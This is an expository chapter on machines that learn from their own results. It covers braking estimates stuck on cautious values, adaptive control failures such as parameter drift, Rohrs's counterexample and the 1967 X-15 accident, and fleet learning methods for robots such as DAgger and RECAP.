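The car in the earlier example could brake at 8 m/s² and needed 25 metres to stop from 20 m/s, ignoring reaction delay. Suppose its software estimates its maximum braking at only 4 m/s², perhaps because the estimate was last updated on icy roads. The software then plans for a stopping distance of 50 metres.

At a red light, the car starts to brake 50 metres from the line, slows at 4 m/s² and stops where it should. The sensors measure the 4 m/s² that the software predicted. A simple learning rule corrects the estimate in proportion to the prediction error:

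new estimate = old estimate + k × (measured − predicted)

Here the error is 4 − 4 = 0, so the estimate stays the same whatever the learning rate k is. The software is treating the braking the car used as evidence of its maximum braking. After a thousand such stops, the log contains a thousand accurate predictions and no sign that the car could have braked at 8 m/s².

The mistake becomes dangerous when a pedestrian steps out 30 metres ahead. Full braking would stop the car with 5 metres to spare. If the software never brakes harder than 4 m/s², the car hits the pedestrian at √(400 − 2 × 4 × 30) ≈ 12.6 m/s, or about 46 km/h.

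Braking reveals an optimistic estimate much sooner. If the estimate is 8 m/s² and the road allows only 7, the car needs 28.6 metres and stops 3.6 metres past the line. The sensors measure 7 m/s², and the learning rule lowers the estimate. With a larger error, the car could crash before any correction. On a road that allows only 4 m/s², it would still be travelling at 14 m/s at the line. Engineers therefore have good reason to start with a cautious estimate, but they can't count on ordinary driving to correct it.

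### Why gentle braking reveals so little

Real tyres cause much the same difficulty. The friction coefficient μ is the largest horizontal force a tyre can transmit divided by the load on it. On a level road, the greatest possible deceleration is roughly μ × 9.8 m/s², so 4 m/s² corresponds to a μ of about 0.4 and 8 m/s² to about 0.8. Ojala (2026) explains in *Mapping Tire-Road Friction Coefficients Along Driven Trajectories* that sensors can generally reveal this maximum only when the tyres reach the limit of their grip.

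A simulated test in *Estimation of Tire-Road Friction for Road Vehicles* (2019) shows how an estimator can stay at its starting value. The car turned more and more sharply on dry pavement with a friction coefficient of 0.8. The estimator began at 0.5 and held that value for 12 seconds, until the front tyres were slipping sideways by more than one degree. It then underestimated the grip until the tyre forces reached their peak. If the car had been driven gently throughout, the estimate would have stayed at 0.5, which implies a maximum deceleration of 4.9 m/s² instead of 7.8 m/s².

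Gentle driving does give some information about grip, because tyres slip slightly even under light braking and the relation between force and slip varies with the road surface. But Ojala notes that this signal is noisy and does not always match the available grip. Some estimators therefore stop updating when the slip is too small to distinguish from sensor noise. This prevents noise from changing the estimate, but it also leaves any existing error uncorrected.

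Ojala's alternative, FrictionMap, processes recorded drives. It keeps only the moments of high slip, calculates the friction at each one and estimates the friction of the road between them, with a measure of uncertainty. Cars that share these maps could use one car's hard stop to estimate grip. The method did better than common onboard estimators in a simulation but, like them, lacks the data to estimate grip if every car brakes gently.

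### When a learner gets stuck

Slivkins, Xu and Zuo (2025), in *Greedy Algorithm for Structured Bandits*, work out when this kind of trap can occur. They study greedy learners, which always choose the action that looks best on the data so far and never experiment. Such a learner can get stuck on a decoy, a false model that recommends an inferior action but predicts the result of that action correctly. In symbols,

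f_dec(a_dec) = f*(a_dec) < f*(a*),

where f* gives the true average reward of each action, a* is the best action, and a_dec is the action that the decoy model f_dec recommends.

Suppose braking early and gently earns 0.6 points, and braking later and harder earns 0.9 because the trip is quicker. A model that predicts 0.6 for gentle braking and 0.1 for hard braking is a decoy, because the car brakes gently, earns the expected 0.6 and never receives a result that contradicts the model.

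Slivkins and colleagues prove that if a decoy exists, a greedy learner that starts with one trial of each action has a nonzero, though possibly very small, probability of choosing the decoy's action for ever. If no decoy exists, the learner's average loss per decision shrinks towards zero. In some problems, enough variety in the situations can replace deliberate experiments. For instance, an emergency that forces a car to brake hard would supply the missing measurement.

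A learner's estimate of an action can become biased even if the learner still takes that action sometimes. Learners return to options that seem good and so correct their overestimates, but they avoid options that seem bad and so keep their underestimates. Denrell and March (2001) called this the "hot stove effect" in *Adaptation as Information Restriction*.

*Adaptive Sampling Policies Imply Biased Beliefs* (Denrell, 2024) gives a numerical example. An option's payoff has a mean of zero and a standard deviation of 1. A learner tries it twice, then ten more times if the average so far is positive, but only once more if it is negative. Early bad luck then has more weight in the final average than early good luck, because fewer later results dilute it. The expected final average is −0.141, and 58.7% of learners end up with a negative one. More trials would gradually remove this bias, whereas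 more gentle stops would give the car no new information about its maximum braking.

A system can produce the missing evidence by deliberately varying its actions. Control engineers use the term "persistent excitation" for continuing variation that is sufficient to identify the unknown parameters. *Autonomous Emergency Braking With Driver-In-The-Loop* (2024) describes methods that apply extra braking or driving torque to make the tyres slip more, which improves the friction estimate. It criticises earlier work for not settling when to start applying this torque, since doing so at the wrong moment could be dangerous. A manufacturer can avoid much of that risk by testing hard braking on a closed track, but the results apply only to the surfaces and tyres tested.

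### Five designs compared

The five designs below differ in where they let results change the system. The speeds are typical, and a single machine may combine several designs.

| Design | Speed of correction | Who checks the change | What an attacker or faulty sensor can alter | Can engineers undo it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frozen model | None until the next release | Engineers, before release | The current estimate and action | No learned change to undo |
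| Changing memory only | Seconds | Software rules; an operator can inspect entries | Stored facts that guide later actions | Yes, by deleting the entry, if they can find it |
| Parameters updated on board | Milliseconds to minutes | Automatic limits; usually no person in time | Behaviour in many situations | Only if the machine keeps earlier versions |
| Fleet data with gated retraining | Days to months | Engineers and release tests | Training records and, if the change passes the tests, every vehicle | Yes, by restoring the old model and removing the bad records |
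| Learning in simulation only | Hours to months; errors in the simulator last until someone finds them | Engineers who validate the simulator and the model | Little from the road; an attacker needs access to the simulator or its source data | Yes, by restoring the simulator and the model |

Suppose a faulty wheel sensor makes a dry bridge seem slippery. A car with a frozen model brakes gently there until a mechanic replaces the sensor. If the car has a memory, the entry "slippery bridge" can remain after the repair, though it affects only that bridge and can expire after a set time.

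If the car adjusts its parameters on board, the false reading could lower its braking estimate on every road. Replacing the sensor would not restore the estimate, because the car would brake too gently to show that the estimate was too low. Fast updates can also make the controller unstable.

In a fleet of thousands of cars, one car's bad records may have little influence, and engineers can exclude them. But a fault common to every car of the same type is harder to spot, and a release could spread the fault's effects to the whole fleet.

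A simulated car can brake at full force a million times without endangering anyone, but it can learn only from the grip its programmers specified. If they set the simulator's maximum deceleration to 4 m/s² because the fleet's logs never showed more, the simulated car will learn the same false limit.

### How much speed is worth

Freezing a model avoids feedback from its own results, but conditions may change while the model stays the same. *Optimising Retraining Frequency for a Paediatric Emergency Department Admission Prediction Model* compared update schedules on past hospital data. Without updates, the model's AUC fell from 0.852 in 2019 to 0.799 in 2024. With weekly retraining, it fell only from 0.851 to 0.838. Monthly retraining did about as well overall as weekly retraining, and would leave several weeks for checks between updates.

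Another hospital simulation, *Simulation of covariate and concept drift in machine learning hospital admission prediction*, found almost no difference between retraining every three months (average AUC 0.892) and every six (0.893). The original model averaged 0.875. These figures do not transfer directly to a car, because the grip under its tyres can change within a second. The hospital simulations also did not test what happens when predictions affect the data.

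The right speed therefore depends on what is changing. A car needs to update its estimate of grip during the drive, but a change in how it recognises pedestrians can usually wait for a gated release. If a slower route is fast enough, it gives people time to check the change. Some of these checks are becoming legal requirements. In June 2026, a UN forum adopted the first global rules for fully driverless systems. According to Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE adopts first-ever global rules allowing fully autonomous vehicles* (2026), manufacturers must demonstrate that their systems pose no unreasonable safety risk, use credible tests and monitor vehicles in service.

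Engineers should also plan how to undo an update before they allow it. Restoring a self-driving car's earlier parameters removes the faulty model, but the records collected while it drove remain in the training set. Unless each record includes the model version that was driving, engineers can't tell which ones to remove, and the next model may learn the same error.

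## Learning on board without losing stability

A robot that updates its own parameters can respond to worn tyres or a new load within seconds, before any engineer has seen the data. Its fast loop and its learning loop run on the same machine at the same time, and each affects the other. Control engineers have studied this combination since the 1950s and know much about how it fails.

### How an adaptive controller works

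An adaptive controller sends commands to the plant, the engineering term for the thing under control, such as an aircraft, a motor or a robot's leg. The controller also has an update law, a rule that uses the plant's response to adjust the controller's parameters when there is an error.

An early example is the "MIT rule" of 1958, which Annaswamy and Fradkov (2021), in *A Historical Perspective of Adaptive Control and Learning*, describe as the core idea behind all later methods:

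rate of change of θ = −k × e × (∂e/∂θ)

Here θ is the adjustable parameter, e is the difference between what the plant does and what it should do, and k sets the speed of learning. The rule moves θ in the direction that reduces the squared error. Autopilot designers were the main people who used it, because an aircraft responds very differently at different speeds and altitudes, and one fixed setting suits only a small part of that range.

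The MIT rule could make a stable aircraft unstable, especially if there was a lag between measuring the error and adjusting the parameter. From the 1960s, engineers therefore derived update laws from a Lyapunov function, a single number that measures how far the system is from its goal and that the law never allows to grow. Take a plant whose error x changes at the rate a·x + u, where a is unknown and u is the command. The controller uses an estimate â in place of a and sets u = −(â + c)·x, with c a positive constant. If the update law raises â at the rate γx², where γ is the learning rate, then the quantity

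V = x² + (â − a)²/γ

changes at the rate −2c·x². It can only fall or stay level, so neither the error nor the estimate can run away, and x shrinks to zero.

But V stops falling once x reaches zero, even if the estimate â is still wrong. The proof therefore guarantees good control, but not that the controller will learn the plant's true parameters. Annaswamy and Fradkov regard this as a strength, because a machine has to behave safely before it has finished learning. However, the wrong estimate becomes a problem when conditions change and the controller has to rely on it.

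### What persistent excitation requires

To learn the true parameters, a controller needs persistent excitation, which the braking example in the previous section lacked. The formal definition concerns φ(t), the list of measured signals that the unknown parameters multiply. A bounded φ is persistently exciting if there are a window length T > 0 and a level α > 0 such that

∫ φ(τ)φ(τ)ᵀ dτ ≥ αI, taken from t to t + T, for every t from the start onwards.

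The matrix φφᵀ measures how much information the signals carry about each combination of parameters, and I is the identity matrix. At any instant, the signals carry information about only one combination. The definition requires every window of length T to cover all of them by at least α, so one varied test drive on the first day is not enough.

Suppose a plant follows y(k+1) = a·y(k) + b·u(k), with a and b both unknown, and the controller always sets u = −2y. Every measured pair (y, u) then lies on the line u = −2y. If a = 1.2 and b = 0.5, the next y is 0.2 times the present one. The same is true if a = 1.0 and b = 0.4. Both sets of values therefore fit the data equally well, however much is collected this way, but they predict different results for any other command.

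Good control removes the variation needed for learning, and perfect control would leave almost none. The controller keeps y close to its target, so the signals are small compared with sensor noise. It also makes the command depend on y, so the two never vary independently.

In 1960, the Soviet engineer Alexander Feldbaum described the resulting conflict as dual control. A command has to steer the plant, which calls for caution, but also probe it, which requires movements that steering alone would not. Too much probing worsens control, but the controller needs enough of it to correct its errors. Annaswamy and Fradkov call the right mixture the grand goal of adaptive control. Because it is hard to calculate, most adaptive controllers act as if their current estimate were correct.

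### An estimate that drifts for two minutes

A simplified balancing robot shows how that shortcut can fail. Let x be the robot's lean in radians, measured 20 times a second. Without control, the lean would grow by 20% at each step, and an off-centre load adds another 0.1 radians each time:

x(k+1) = a·x(k) + u(k) + d, with a = 1.2 and d = 0.1

The controller knows nothing about the load. It tries to cancel the growth with u(k) = −â(k)·x(k), and updates its estimate after every step:

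â(k+1) = â(k) + γ·x(k)·x(k+1), with γ = 0.1

Suppose â starts at 1.2, the correct value. The command cancels the growth completely, but the load still leaves the robot leaning by 0.1 radians. The update law raises â in response to any remaining lean, as if â were too low.

Let δ = â − a be the error in the estimate. Combining the first two equations gives x(k+1) = −δ·x(k) + d, so the lean settles at d/(1 + δ). Each step then raises δ by γx² = 0.001/(1 + δ)². Adding up these increases shows that it takes about [(1 + δ)³ − 1]/0.003 steps to reach a given δ.

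| Step | Estimate â | Error δ | Steady lean |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.20 | 0 | 5.7° |
| 320 | 1.45 | 0.25 | 4.6° |
| 790 | 1.70 | 0.50 | 3.8° |
| 1,450 | 1.95 | 0.75 | 3.3° |
| 2,330 | 2.20 | 1.00 | 2.9° |

The robot stands straighter as its estimate gets worse, because the growing command also pushes back harder against the load. A smaller lean is therefore not evidence that the learning is going well.

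When δ passes 1, after nearly two minutes, each small wobble is followed by a larger one in the opposite direction. The wobble takes time to become visible. Suppose it has grown as large as the steady lean by the time δ reaches 1.1. About 26 steps (1.3 seconds) later, the robot leans 0.39 radians (22°), about eight times as far as before. Engineers call this a burst.

The violent movement also supplies the missing data. Because the lean now changes sign at every step, x(k)·x(k+1) is negative and the update law lowers â. In this example, if the robot is still upright, δ falls to about 0.9 and the oscillation dies out. The correction goes no further than that, and because the load is still there, the slow drift resumes and δ returns to 1 after roughly 400 steps.

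The fault arises because the controller uses a single number to account for a steady lean, which could come from a wrong estimate of a or from a load. When x is almost constant, the data can't separate the two. Annaswamy and Fradkov describe a similar case from 1985 with two unknown plant parameters, where trouble also starts as the loop's coefficient, here a − â, approaches −1. They warn that bursts can occur in any system that identifies and controls a plant at the same time.

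Engineers can detect the drift by recording the estimate as well as the control error. They can also give the robot a small push and measure how quickly the wobble fades. When δ is 0.5, the wobble halves at each step, but at 0.95 it takes about 14 steps to halve. A one-minute test that measured only the average lean would not reveal the problem.

### Rohrs and the dynamics left out of the model

The Lyapunov proof above rules out a runaway estimate only if the plant has no disturbance. A steady disturbance d changes the rate of change of V to −2c·x² + 2x·d, which is positive whenever x lies between zero and d/c. The guarantee therefore fails when x is small, which is when the control is working well. The update law can only raise â, so the estimate keeps climbing.

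In the simple plant of that proof, a growing estimate is harmless because stronger feedback only reduces the error faster. Real plants have motors, sensors and flexible parts that respond with a delay, and designers often leave these delays out of the model. Charles Rohrs and colleagues showed in the early 1980s that the standard update laws, including those with Lyapunov proofs, could fail when there were disturbances or such unmodelled dynamics.

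Rohrs's best-known example uses a plant that the designer believes to be 2/(s + 1), in the notation engineers use for linear systems. This plant is stable with feedback of any strength k. The real plant has an extra fast response, 229/(s² + 30s + 229), which settles in a fraction of a second and looks safe to ignore. With it, the equation that determines stability becomes

s³ + 31s² + 259s + 229 + 458k = 0

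The loop is stable only if 31 × 259 is greater than 229 + 458k, so k must stay below about 17. At that limit, the plant oscillates 2.6 times a second. An adaptive law designed for the simple plant does not keep k below this limit, and a small persistent disturbance can push k above it.

The earlier proofs were correct for the plants they described, but the finding showed that their assumptions left out conditions that almost every real machine encounters. It prompted a decade of work on more robust laws. One result from that work is that the errors and estimates stay bounded if the level of persistent excitation exceeds a constant times the largest disturbance. With too little excitation, some disturbances can drive the estimates to infinity.

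### The X-15 accident of 1967

Two decades before those results, an adaptive controller was already flying on the X-15, a rocket plane that NASA and the US Air Force used to study flight at up to 6.7 times the speed of sound. The controller, called the MH-96, was on the X-15-3, one of the three aircraft. It adjusted its gains, which set how far it moved the control surfaces for a given error.

NASA's *Experience with the X-15 Adaptive Flight Control System* (1971) explains how the MH-96 set its gains. It raised each gain until the aircraft's controls began a slight, self-sustaining oscillation, called a limit cycle, at the edge of instability. It then held the oscillation below a preset size. The controller used this oscillation, which it produced itself, to determine how much gain the aircraft could take, so it didn't need to measure the air outside.

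The MH-96 worked well for most of 65 flights. Pilots rated it above the fixed-gain controllers of the other two aircraft at high altitude and on re-entry, when the air thickens quickly and the control surfaces regain their effect. But turbulence, electrical noise and the pilot's own commands could look like the start of an oscillation, and the controller then cut the gain when the aircraft needed it. Large commands could also saturate the electronics and hide a real oscillation, so the gain rose when it should have fallen.

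On November 15, 1967, Major Michael Adams flew the X-15-3 to about 261,000 feet. Barshi, Statler and Orr reconstruct the flight second by second in *The Human Factors of an Early Space Accident*. One minute after launch, the motor of an experiment on the wing began to arc, disturbing the electrical system for nearly three minutes. Warning lights came on, and Adams reported losing the automatic damping in pitch and roll. The aircraft's nose was drifting to the right. Adams was using an attitude display with two modes, and probably misread it while correcting the aircraft by hand. Ground controllers kept telling him he was in good shape.

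Just under four minutes after launch, Adams reported a spin. The aircraft came out of it 29 seconds later, upside down in a 45° dive. Seven seconds after that, the MH-96 entered a limit cycle that drove the control surfaces back and forth through their full range at their maximum rate of 26° a second. The aircraft began to break up 17 seconds later, and Adams was killed.

Barshi and colleagues attribute the break-up to the loads from this limit cycle. A later NASA article on the same analysis adds that the oscillation prevented the aircraft from recovering in pitch. It was already known that the MH-96 could oscillate when it operated close to maximum gain. According to the 1971 report, saturation in either pitch or roll also took away control of the other, because the same tail surfaces controlled both.

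Adaptation was therefore a direct cause of the final break-up, but the accident began with the arcing motor, which managers had allowed on board without testing it for high altitude. Barshi and colleagues also conclude that the flight could very likely have been recovered if ground control had ended the mission at the first clear signs of malfunction. Even after the spin, the limit cycle would probably not have occurred if Adams had switched off the MH-96 when he took manual control, as the procedure required. *The X-15 3-65 Accident* (Orr, Statler and Barshi, 2014) likewise attributes the accident to a combination of electrical, control and instrument failures rather than to the controller alone.

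Dydek, Annaswamy and Lavretsky had earlier simulated the flight in *Adaptive Control and the NASA X–15 Program*. They had no recorded data from it, so they modeled the electrical fault as an 80% loss of effectiveness in one control surface. The simulated MH-96 lost control, and their own adaptive controller recovered. They concluded that a modern design would have flown all 200 or so X-15 missions safely. That conclusion goes well beyond the evidence, because the simulation did not reproduce the recovery from the spin. The fault they assumed also differs from electrical noise that misleads the controller, the instruments and the pilot together.

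The controller compensates for saturation by calculating how much of the error arose because a control surface had reached its limit, and subtracting that part before updating its parameters. Otherwise, the update law would keep calling for more movement than the surface could provide.

*A Comprehensive Analysis of the X-15 Flight 3-65 Accident* (Dennehy, Orr and colleagues, 2014) describes the crash as the only aerospace accident up to then to kill a crew member on a vehicle with adaptive flight control. NASA applied lessons from the accident to the controller for its Space Launch System rocket. A fixed-gain controller provides the basic control, and an adaptive part raises the gain when the rocket strays too far from its course and lowers it when it detects unwanted oscillation. In 2013, NASA tested the software on an F/A-18 jet that flew more than 100 simulated rocket trajectories.

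### Neural networks that keep learning in the loop

The controllers described so far adjust a few numbers with a clear physical meaning. A neural network can represent more complicated plants, but the proofs are harder to extend to it. Annaswamy and Fradkov note that many adaptive designs with deep networks adjust only the last layer, because adjusting the hidden layers makes it very difficult to prove that the learning converges.

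Lippi (2026), in *Learning Changes the World and Then What Was Learned has Changed*, separates three errors that affect a network trained offline and then put in control:

- The closed-loop identification error arises while engineers collect training data. An unstable robot needs some controller to keep it upright, and that controller reacts to disturbances such as gusts. The network may then attribute to the commands what the gusts caused.
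- The action error arises at deployment, when the network's own commands cause the distribution shift described earlier.
- The tracking error remains when the network keeps learning. The best parameters change with the robot's situation, and the actual ones lag behind.

Lippi's answer to the action error is to keep updating the network during use, but slowly enough for the robot's motion to settle between significant changes in the parameters. Engineers call this separation of time scales. The update is safe under two conditions. The ordinary controller underneath must keep the robot stable for every fixed setting of the network, and the learning rates must satisfy

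λmax(Γ) < 2/L

where Γ is the matrix of learning rates, λmax is its largest eigenvalue, and L is the steepest curvature of the loss, the function that training tries to minimise. With one parameter and a curvature of 10, the limit is 0.2. At a rate of 0.05, each update halves the parameter's error. At 0.25, each update overshoots and leaves an error one and a half times as large on the other side.

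The balancing robot shows why both conditions matter. Its learning was very slow compared with its motion, but once δ passed 1 the robot was unstable even with the estimate held fixed, so a small learning rate could not stabilize it.

Lippi tested the idea in simulation on x(k+1) = 1.05x + 0.15x³ + u + noise, a simple model of an exoskeleton joint that stiffens as it bends. The network had eight hidden neurons and trained on 150 samples of small movements, up to about 0.3 radians. At 0.3 radians, the cubic term contributes only 0.004, so the network could hardly detect it. At 1 radian, it contributes 0.15, or 37 times as much. The test then used large movements, with a conventional controller still running underneath the network.

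With its parameters frozen, the network lost control in 64 of 100 runs. In the other 36, its mean squared tracking error was 0.122, compared with 0.204 for the conventional controller alone. A network that kept learning, with a cap on the size of each gradient, reduced the error to 0.0044. When it learned too slowly, the error averaged 0.71 and varied widely between runs. A high learning rate without the cap gave an error of 19.3, which means the joint was typically more than 4 radians from its target.

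These results are good evidence for choosing the learning rate carefully, but weaker evidence against frozen models in general. The averages cover only the 36 runs in which the frozen network stayed stable, so they leave out the hardest runs. The experimenter also changed the task, from small to large movements, which would have created a shift whatever the network did. Training on some large movements first would be the obvious comparison. A classical adaptive controller with a simple linear structure reached an error of 0.0062, almost as good as the learning network, and with stronger guarantees.

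The theory does not fully cover the test either. Lippi acknowledges that engineers can't calculate L in real time for a realistic network, and caps the gradients as a practical substitute. Lippi's earlier hardware work on disturbance compensation and on recognising the phases of walking provides some supporting evidence. Trained networks did worse once they were in the loop, and needed continuous learning to recover.

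A network that learns from only the latest sample also becomes very good at the current movement and forgets others. This is harmless for a joint that repeats one cycle, but not for a leg that must switch between walking and climbing stairs. Lippi suggests that a robot with such a leg may need to keep old samples and train on them alongside new ones. A robot can also avoid forgetting by updating only an estimate and leaving its parameters unchanged, as the four-legged robot in the first section does.

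### Remedies and what each one costs

Engineers can stop an estimate from drifting in several ways. The table shows each one applied to the balancing robot, whose estimate would otherwise reach the danger point of δ = 1 after about 2,300 steps.

| Remedy | Setting | Effect on the error δ | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dead zone | No update while the lean is below 0.12 | Stays at 0 | a can rise to 1.37 before the controller reacts |
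| Bounded parameter | Keep â between 1.0 and 1.8 | Stops at 0.6 | No permitted estimate works if a exceeds 2.8 |
| Leakage | Move â 0.1% of the way back to 1.2 at each step | Settles near 0.47 | The controller forgets real changes in quiet periods |
| Slow updates | Reduce γ from 0.1 to 0.01 | Reaches 1 after 23,000 steps | Real changes take ten times as long to learn |
| Deliberate probing | Add 0.1 or −0.1 to each command at random | Settles near 0.41 | Typical lean rises to 0.13 |

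A dead zone works only if the designer knows how large the disturbances can be. If a heavier load pushed the robot by more than 0.24 at each step, the lean would stay above 0.12 and δ would still drift past 1. Some of the friction estimators in the previous section also use a dead zone.

Bounds on a parameter are the most dependable protection when engineers know its plausible range. Annaswamy and Fradkov report that keeping the parameters inside a bounded set can also protect against unmodelled dynamics, the problem that Rohrs raised. This works only if every value inside the bounds keeps the real machine, with its delays, stable. A range that looks physically reasonable may be too wide. In Rohrs's example, a bound that allowed gains of up to 20 would have given no protection.

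Leakage pulls the estimate towards a value the designer trusts, much as regularisation in machine learning discourages large parameters. The pull is always present, so it also biases a correct estimate. A robot that has learned to carry a heavy load may lose that knowledge while idle and have to relearn it when it next moves.

Slow updates are the weakest remedy when used alone. With γ = 0.01, the balancing robot would run for 19 minutes before its estimate became dangerous. The robot would pass a longer test, but the load would still push the estimate in the wrong direction.

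Probing is the only remedy in the table that adds information. The random pushes make the lean vary, so the update law receives evidence against a high estimate before the robot becomes unstable. Some error remains because the controller still cannot represent the load. If it also estimated d as a second parameter, the variation would let it distinguish the two causes. The drawback is that the robot never stands quite still, which may be acceptable for an empty machine in a warehouse but not for an exoskeleton with a person inside.

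Designers can reduce the drawbacks of probing by doing it only when it is safe, for example during a short routine before each shift, and keeping tight bounds on the parameters for the rest of the day. The robot will then not learn about a load it picks up at noon until the next routine. Some machines can instead use data from others in their fleet. A separate check on commands can limit the damage from a bad estimate, but it does not correct the estimate.

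## Learning from a fleet of deployed robots

Robots that run the same policy can pool their experience, so one robot's mistake can improve the next version of the policy for all of them. In the largest training run described here, 96 robots worked a total of 660 hours in one day. A single robot working eight hours a day would need more than 80 days to match that. Large robot policies usually start by imitating people, and fleet data can correct a basic weakness of imitation.

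### How small imitation errors add up

Suppose a policy that imitates an expert chooses a wrong action with probability ε at each step in situations that the expert's recordings cover. Let the error of a run be the number of wrong actions in its T steps.

A wrong action may take the robot outside the recorded situations, like the delivery robot that drifted towards the kerb. In the worst case, every later action is then wrong too. A first mistake at step 1 costs T, a first mistake at step 2 costs T − 1, and so on, so the expected cost is at most

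ε × [T + (T − 1) + … + 1] = εT(T + 1)/2

Engineers call this compounding error and describe the bound as "order εT²", ignoring constant factors. If the training data also cover the situations the policy reaches, the error rate stays at ε and the expected total loss is εT.

With ε = 0.001 and T = 100, εT² is 10 wrong actions per run (the sum above gives 5.05), while εT is 0.1. Doubling the length of the run quadruples εT² but only doubles εT.

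Real tasks can be much longer. Packing a phone and its accessories into a box, one of the tasks below, takes about 3,500 recorded time steps. At that length, the linear figure εT is 3.5, while εT² is 12,250. The quadratic bound is then larger than the number of steps, so it no longer guarantees anything.

Both figures simplify what happens on a real robot. The quadratic figure is a worst case, and a gripper that closes a millimetre off target often still picks up the cup. The linear figure assumes that the robot can get back on course after a mistake, which it can't do after spilling the coffee.

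### DAgger and human takeovers

To get from the quadratic bound to the linear one, engineers need expert actions for the situations that the policy's own mistakes produce. Stéphane Ross, Geoffrey Gordon and Drew Bagnell proposed a way to collect them in 2011. Their method is called DAgger, short for "dataset aggregation". In its simplest form it has five steps:

1. Engineers train a first policy on expert demonstrations.
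2. The robot runs this policy while the software records its observations.
3. An expert gives the right action for each observation, whatever the robot did.
4. Engineers add these pairs to all the earlier data and train a new policy on the whole set.
5. They repeat steps 2 to 4 with the new policy.

If a delivery robot drifts ten centimetres towards the kerb, the next training set will contain that view of the pavement and the steering command that brings the robot back on course. The old data stay in the set because the new policy must still handle situations where the robot hasn't drifted.

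The third step is difficult with a real robot. A machine with two seven-jointed arms may need 14 joint positions 30 times a second, and nobody can supply those by watching a video. The robot also has to keep following a poor policy while it collects the observations.

Human-gated DAgger (HG-DAgger) avoids both problems. An operator watches the robot, takes over by remote control when it needs correcting, then hands control back. The operator's actions during the takeover become the training targets.

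*Learning from Fleet Experience* (Yu, Yu and colleagues, 2026) reports that this method raised average success on five tabletop tasks from 36.3% to 81.0%. On the harder tasks, however, training with one robot could leave the policy worse than before, perhaps because it adapted to one robot's surroundings and one operator's habits. With larger fleets, success levelled off on two tasks and declined on a third, possibly because the operators could not watch so many robots closely enough.

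Amin, Aniceto and colleagues (2025) point out in *π∗0.6* that takeovers also disrupt the robot's work, that even experts correct inconsistently, and that corrections do little for subtler qualities such as speed. The operators' skill matters too. In the experiments by Yu and colleagues, people steering the robots by hand succeeded in about 81% of runs, almost the same rate as the policies trained on their corrections. The match may be a coincidence, but a policy that only copies people has no direct way to become more reliable than they are.

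### RECAP and learning from outcomes

A robot can surpass its teachers if training also uses the results of its own attempts. In *π∗0.6* (2025), a post about its own system, Physical Intelligence compares the process to learning to assemble boxes. A teacher shows the basics, then corrects mistakes, and then the learner has to practise.

Practice shows whether each attempt succeeded, but not which actions were good. A run labelled "failed" may contain thousands of motor commands, most of them good. Amin, Aniceto and colleagues (2026), in the conference version of *π∗0.6*, address this with RECAP, a reinforcement learning method. The robot receives a reward of −1 for every step, 0 for a successful finish and a large penalty for a failed one. A second network, the value function V, learns to predict the total reward still to come. In a run that will succeed, this is minus the number of steps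 left.

The value function makes it possible to score a short stretch of N steps. The score is called the advantage:

advantage = rewards during the N steps + V(afterwards) − V(before)

Suppose a robot is folding a shirt and the predicted remaining time is 4,000 steps, or 80 seconds at 50 steps a second. After the robot works for 50 steps, the prediction falls to 3,900. The advantage is −50 − 3,900 + 4,000 = 50, because one second of work cut the predicted remaining time by two seconds. If an arm swings up and crumples the shirt instead, the prediction might rise to 4,500. The advantage would then be −50 − 4,500 + 4,000 = −550.

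RECAP trains the policy on both good and bad actions. It adds "Advantage: positive" to the input if the action's score exceeds a threshold for the task, and "Advantage: negative" otherwise. When the robot works, its input always contains the positive label, so the policy produces the kind of action that led to faster progress in training. Actions from human takeovers always count as positive, though Amin and colleagues acknowledge that people's corrections are not always the best possible ones.

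In each round of RECAP, the robots collect a batch of runs, people label the outcomes, and engineers retrain the value function and then the policy. Each round averaged about 200 hours of computing on an H100 graphics processor.

The largest gains came on folding varied laundry and making espresso, where throughput (successful runs per hour) more than doubled and the failure rate fell by about half compared with a policy fine-tuned on demonstrations of the task. On T-shirts and shorts, four robots collected 300 runs in each of two rounds without human corrections, and throughput rose by 50%.

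Progress was less smooth in box assembly, where each round used 600 autonomous runs and 360 with takeovers. Throughput fell after the first round and doubled in the second. If a company had released the first update automatically, its robots would have become slower.

RECAP can also remove a specific fault. A robot that often folded a T-shirt with the collar in the wrong position succeeded 97% of the time after two rounds of 600 runs each. But this test used one orange T-shirt in a fixed starting position, so it is weak evidence about other clothes.

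The robots made espresso for 13 hours and folded laundry in an unfamiliar home for over two hours. These runs show endurance, but the success rates come from separate trials with time limits. Amin and colleagues allowed 200 seconds to make an espresso and 600 to assemble a box, and most failed box attempts ran out of time.

Data from paying customers may also help. Physical Intelligence reports that adding data from the robot company Weave to its initial training cut human interventions per load of laundry by 50% and missed grasps by 42%. This result comes from ordinary supervised training of an earlier model, so it supports using deployment data but does not test RECAP.

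### Learning While Deploying

In *Learning while Deploying*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2026) updated the policy while the robots were still at work. Sixteen two-armed robots shared one policy across eight tasks. Four tasks involved restocking groceries. The other four were brewing tea, making juice, mixing cocktails and packing shoes, and each took three to five minutes.

The system has three main parts, and the first is a replay buffer, a store of past experience from which training draws repeatedly. Each entry holds a situation, the chunk of actions that followed, the reward and the next situation. Before the robots started, the buffer held 652.5 hours of data:

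- 336.6 hours of demonstrations
- 88.8 hours of successful runs by earlier policies
- 39.2 hours of failed runs by earlier policies
- 187.9 hours in which people deliberately explored ways to fail

New runs go into a second buffer, and each training batch takes about half its entries from the new buffer and half from the old one. By the end of the experiment, the new buffer held about 60 robot-hours, so training used an hour of new data roughly 11 times as often as an hour of old data.

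The second part, the critic, is a network that scores a proposed chunk of 30 actions, or one second of movement. Because the reward is 1 for success and 0 otherwise, the score is roughly the chance of success, with a small discount for delay. The discount factor is 0.9999 per step, so certain success five minutes (9,000 steps) away scores about 0.41. Training moves the score of each chunk towards a target:

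target = reward + 0.9999³⁰ × value of the next situation

To estimate that last value, the system takes a high quantile of the critic's scores for actions already recorded in similar situations. Suppose eight of ten recorded actions score 0.2 and two score 0.8. The average is 0.32, but the 0.9 quantile is 0.8, which reflects that a good action is available. The target for the previous chunk is then 0.997 × 0.8 ≈ 0.80. Repeated updates pass information about success backwards from the end of a run, one second at a time. The method uses a lower quantile if the scores are widely spread, because a high score may then be an error.

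The third part, the policy update, makes high-scoring actions more likely but keeps the policy close to the one that imitated people:

new probability ∝ imitation probability × exp(score/λ)

Wang and colleagues set λ to 2. If two actions start out equally likely and score 0.9 and 0.5, the formula makes the higher-scoring one e^0.2 ≈ 1.22 times as likely as the other. The policy generates actions by refining random noise in several small steps. Passing the critic's correction back through all of these steps is slow and unstable, so a technique called adjoint matching turns the correction into a separate target for each step.

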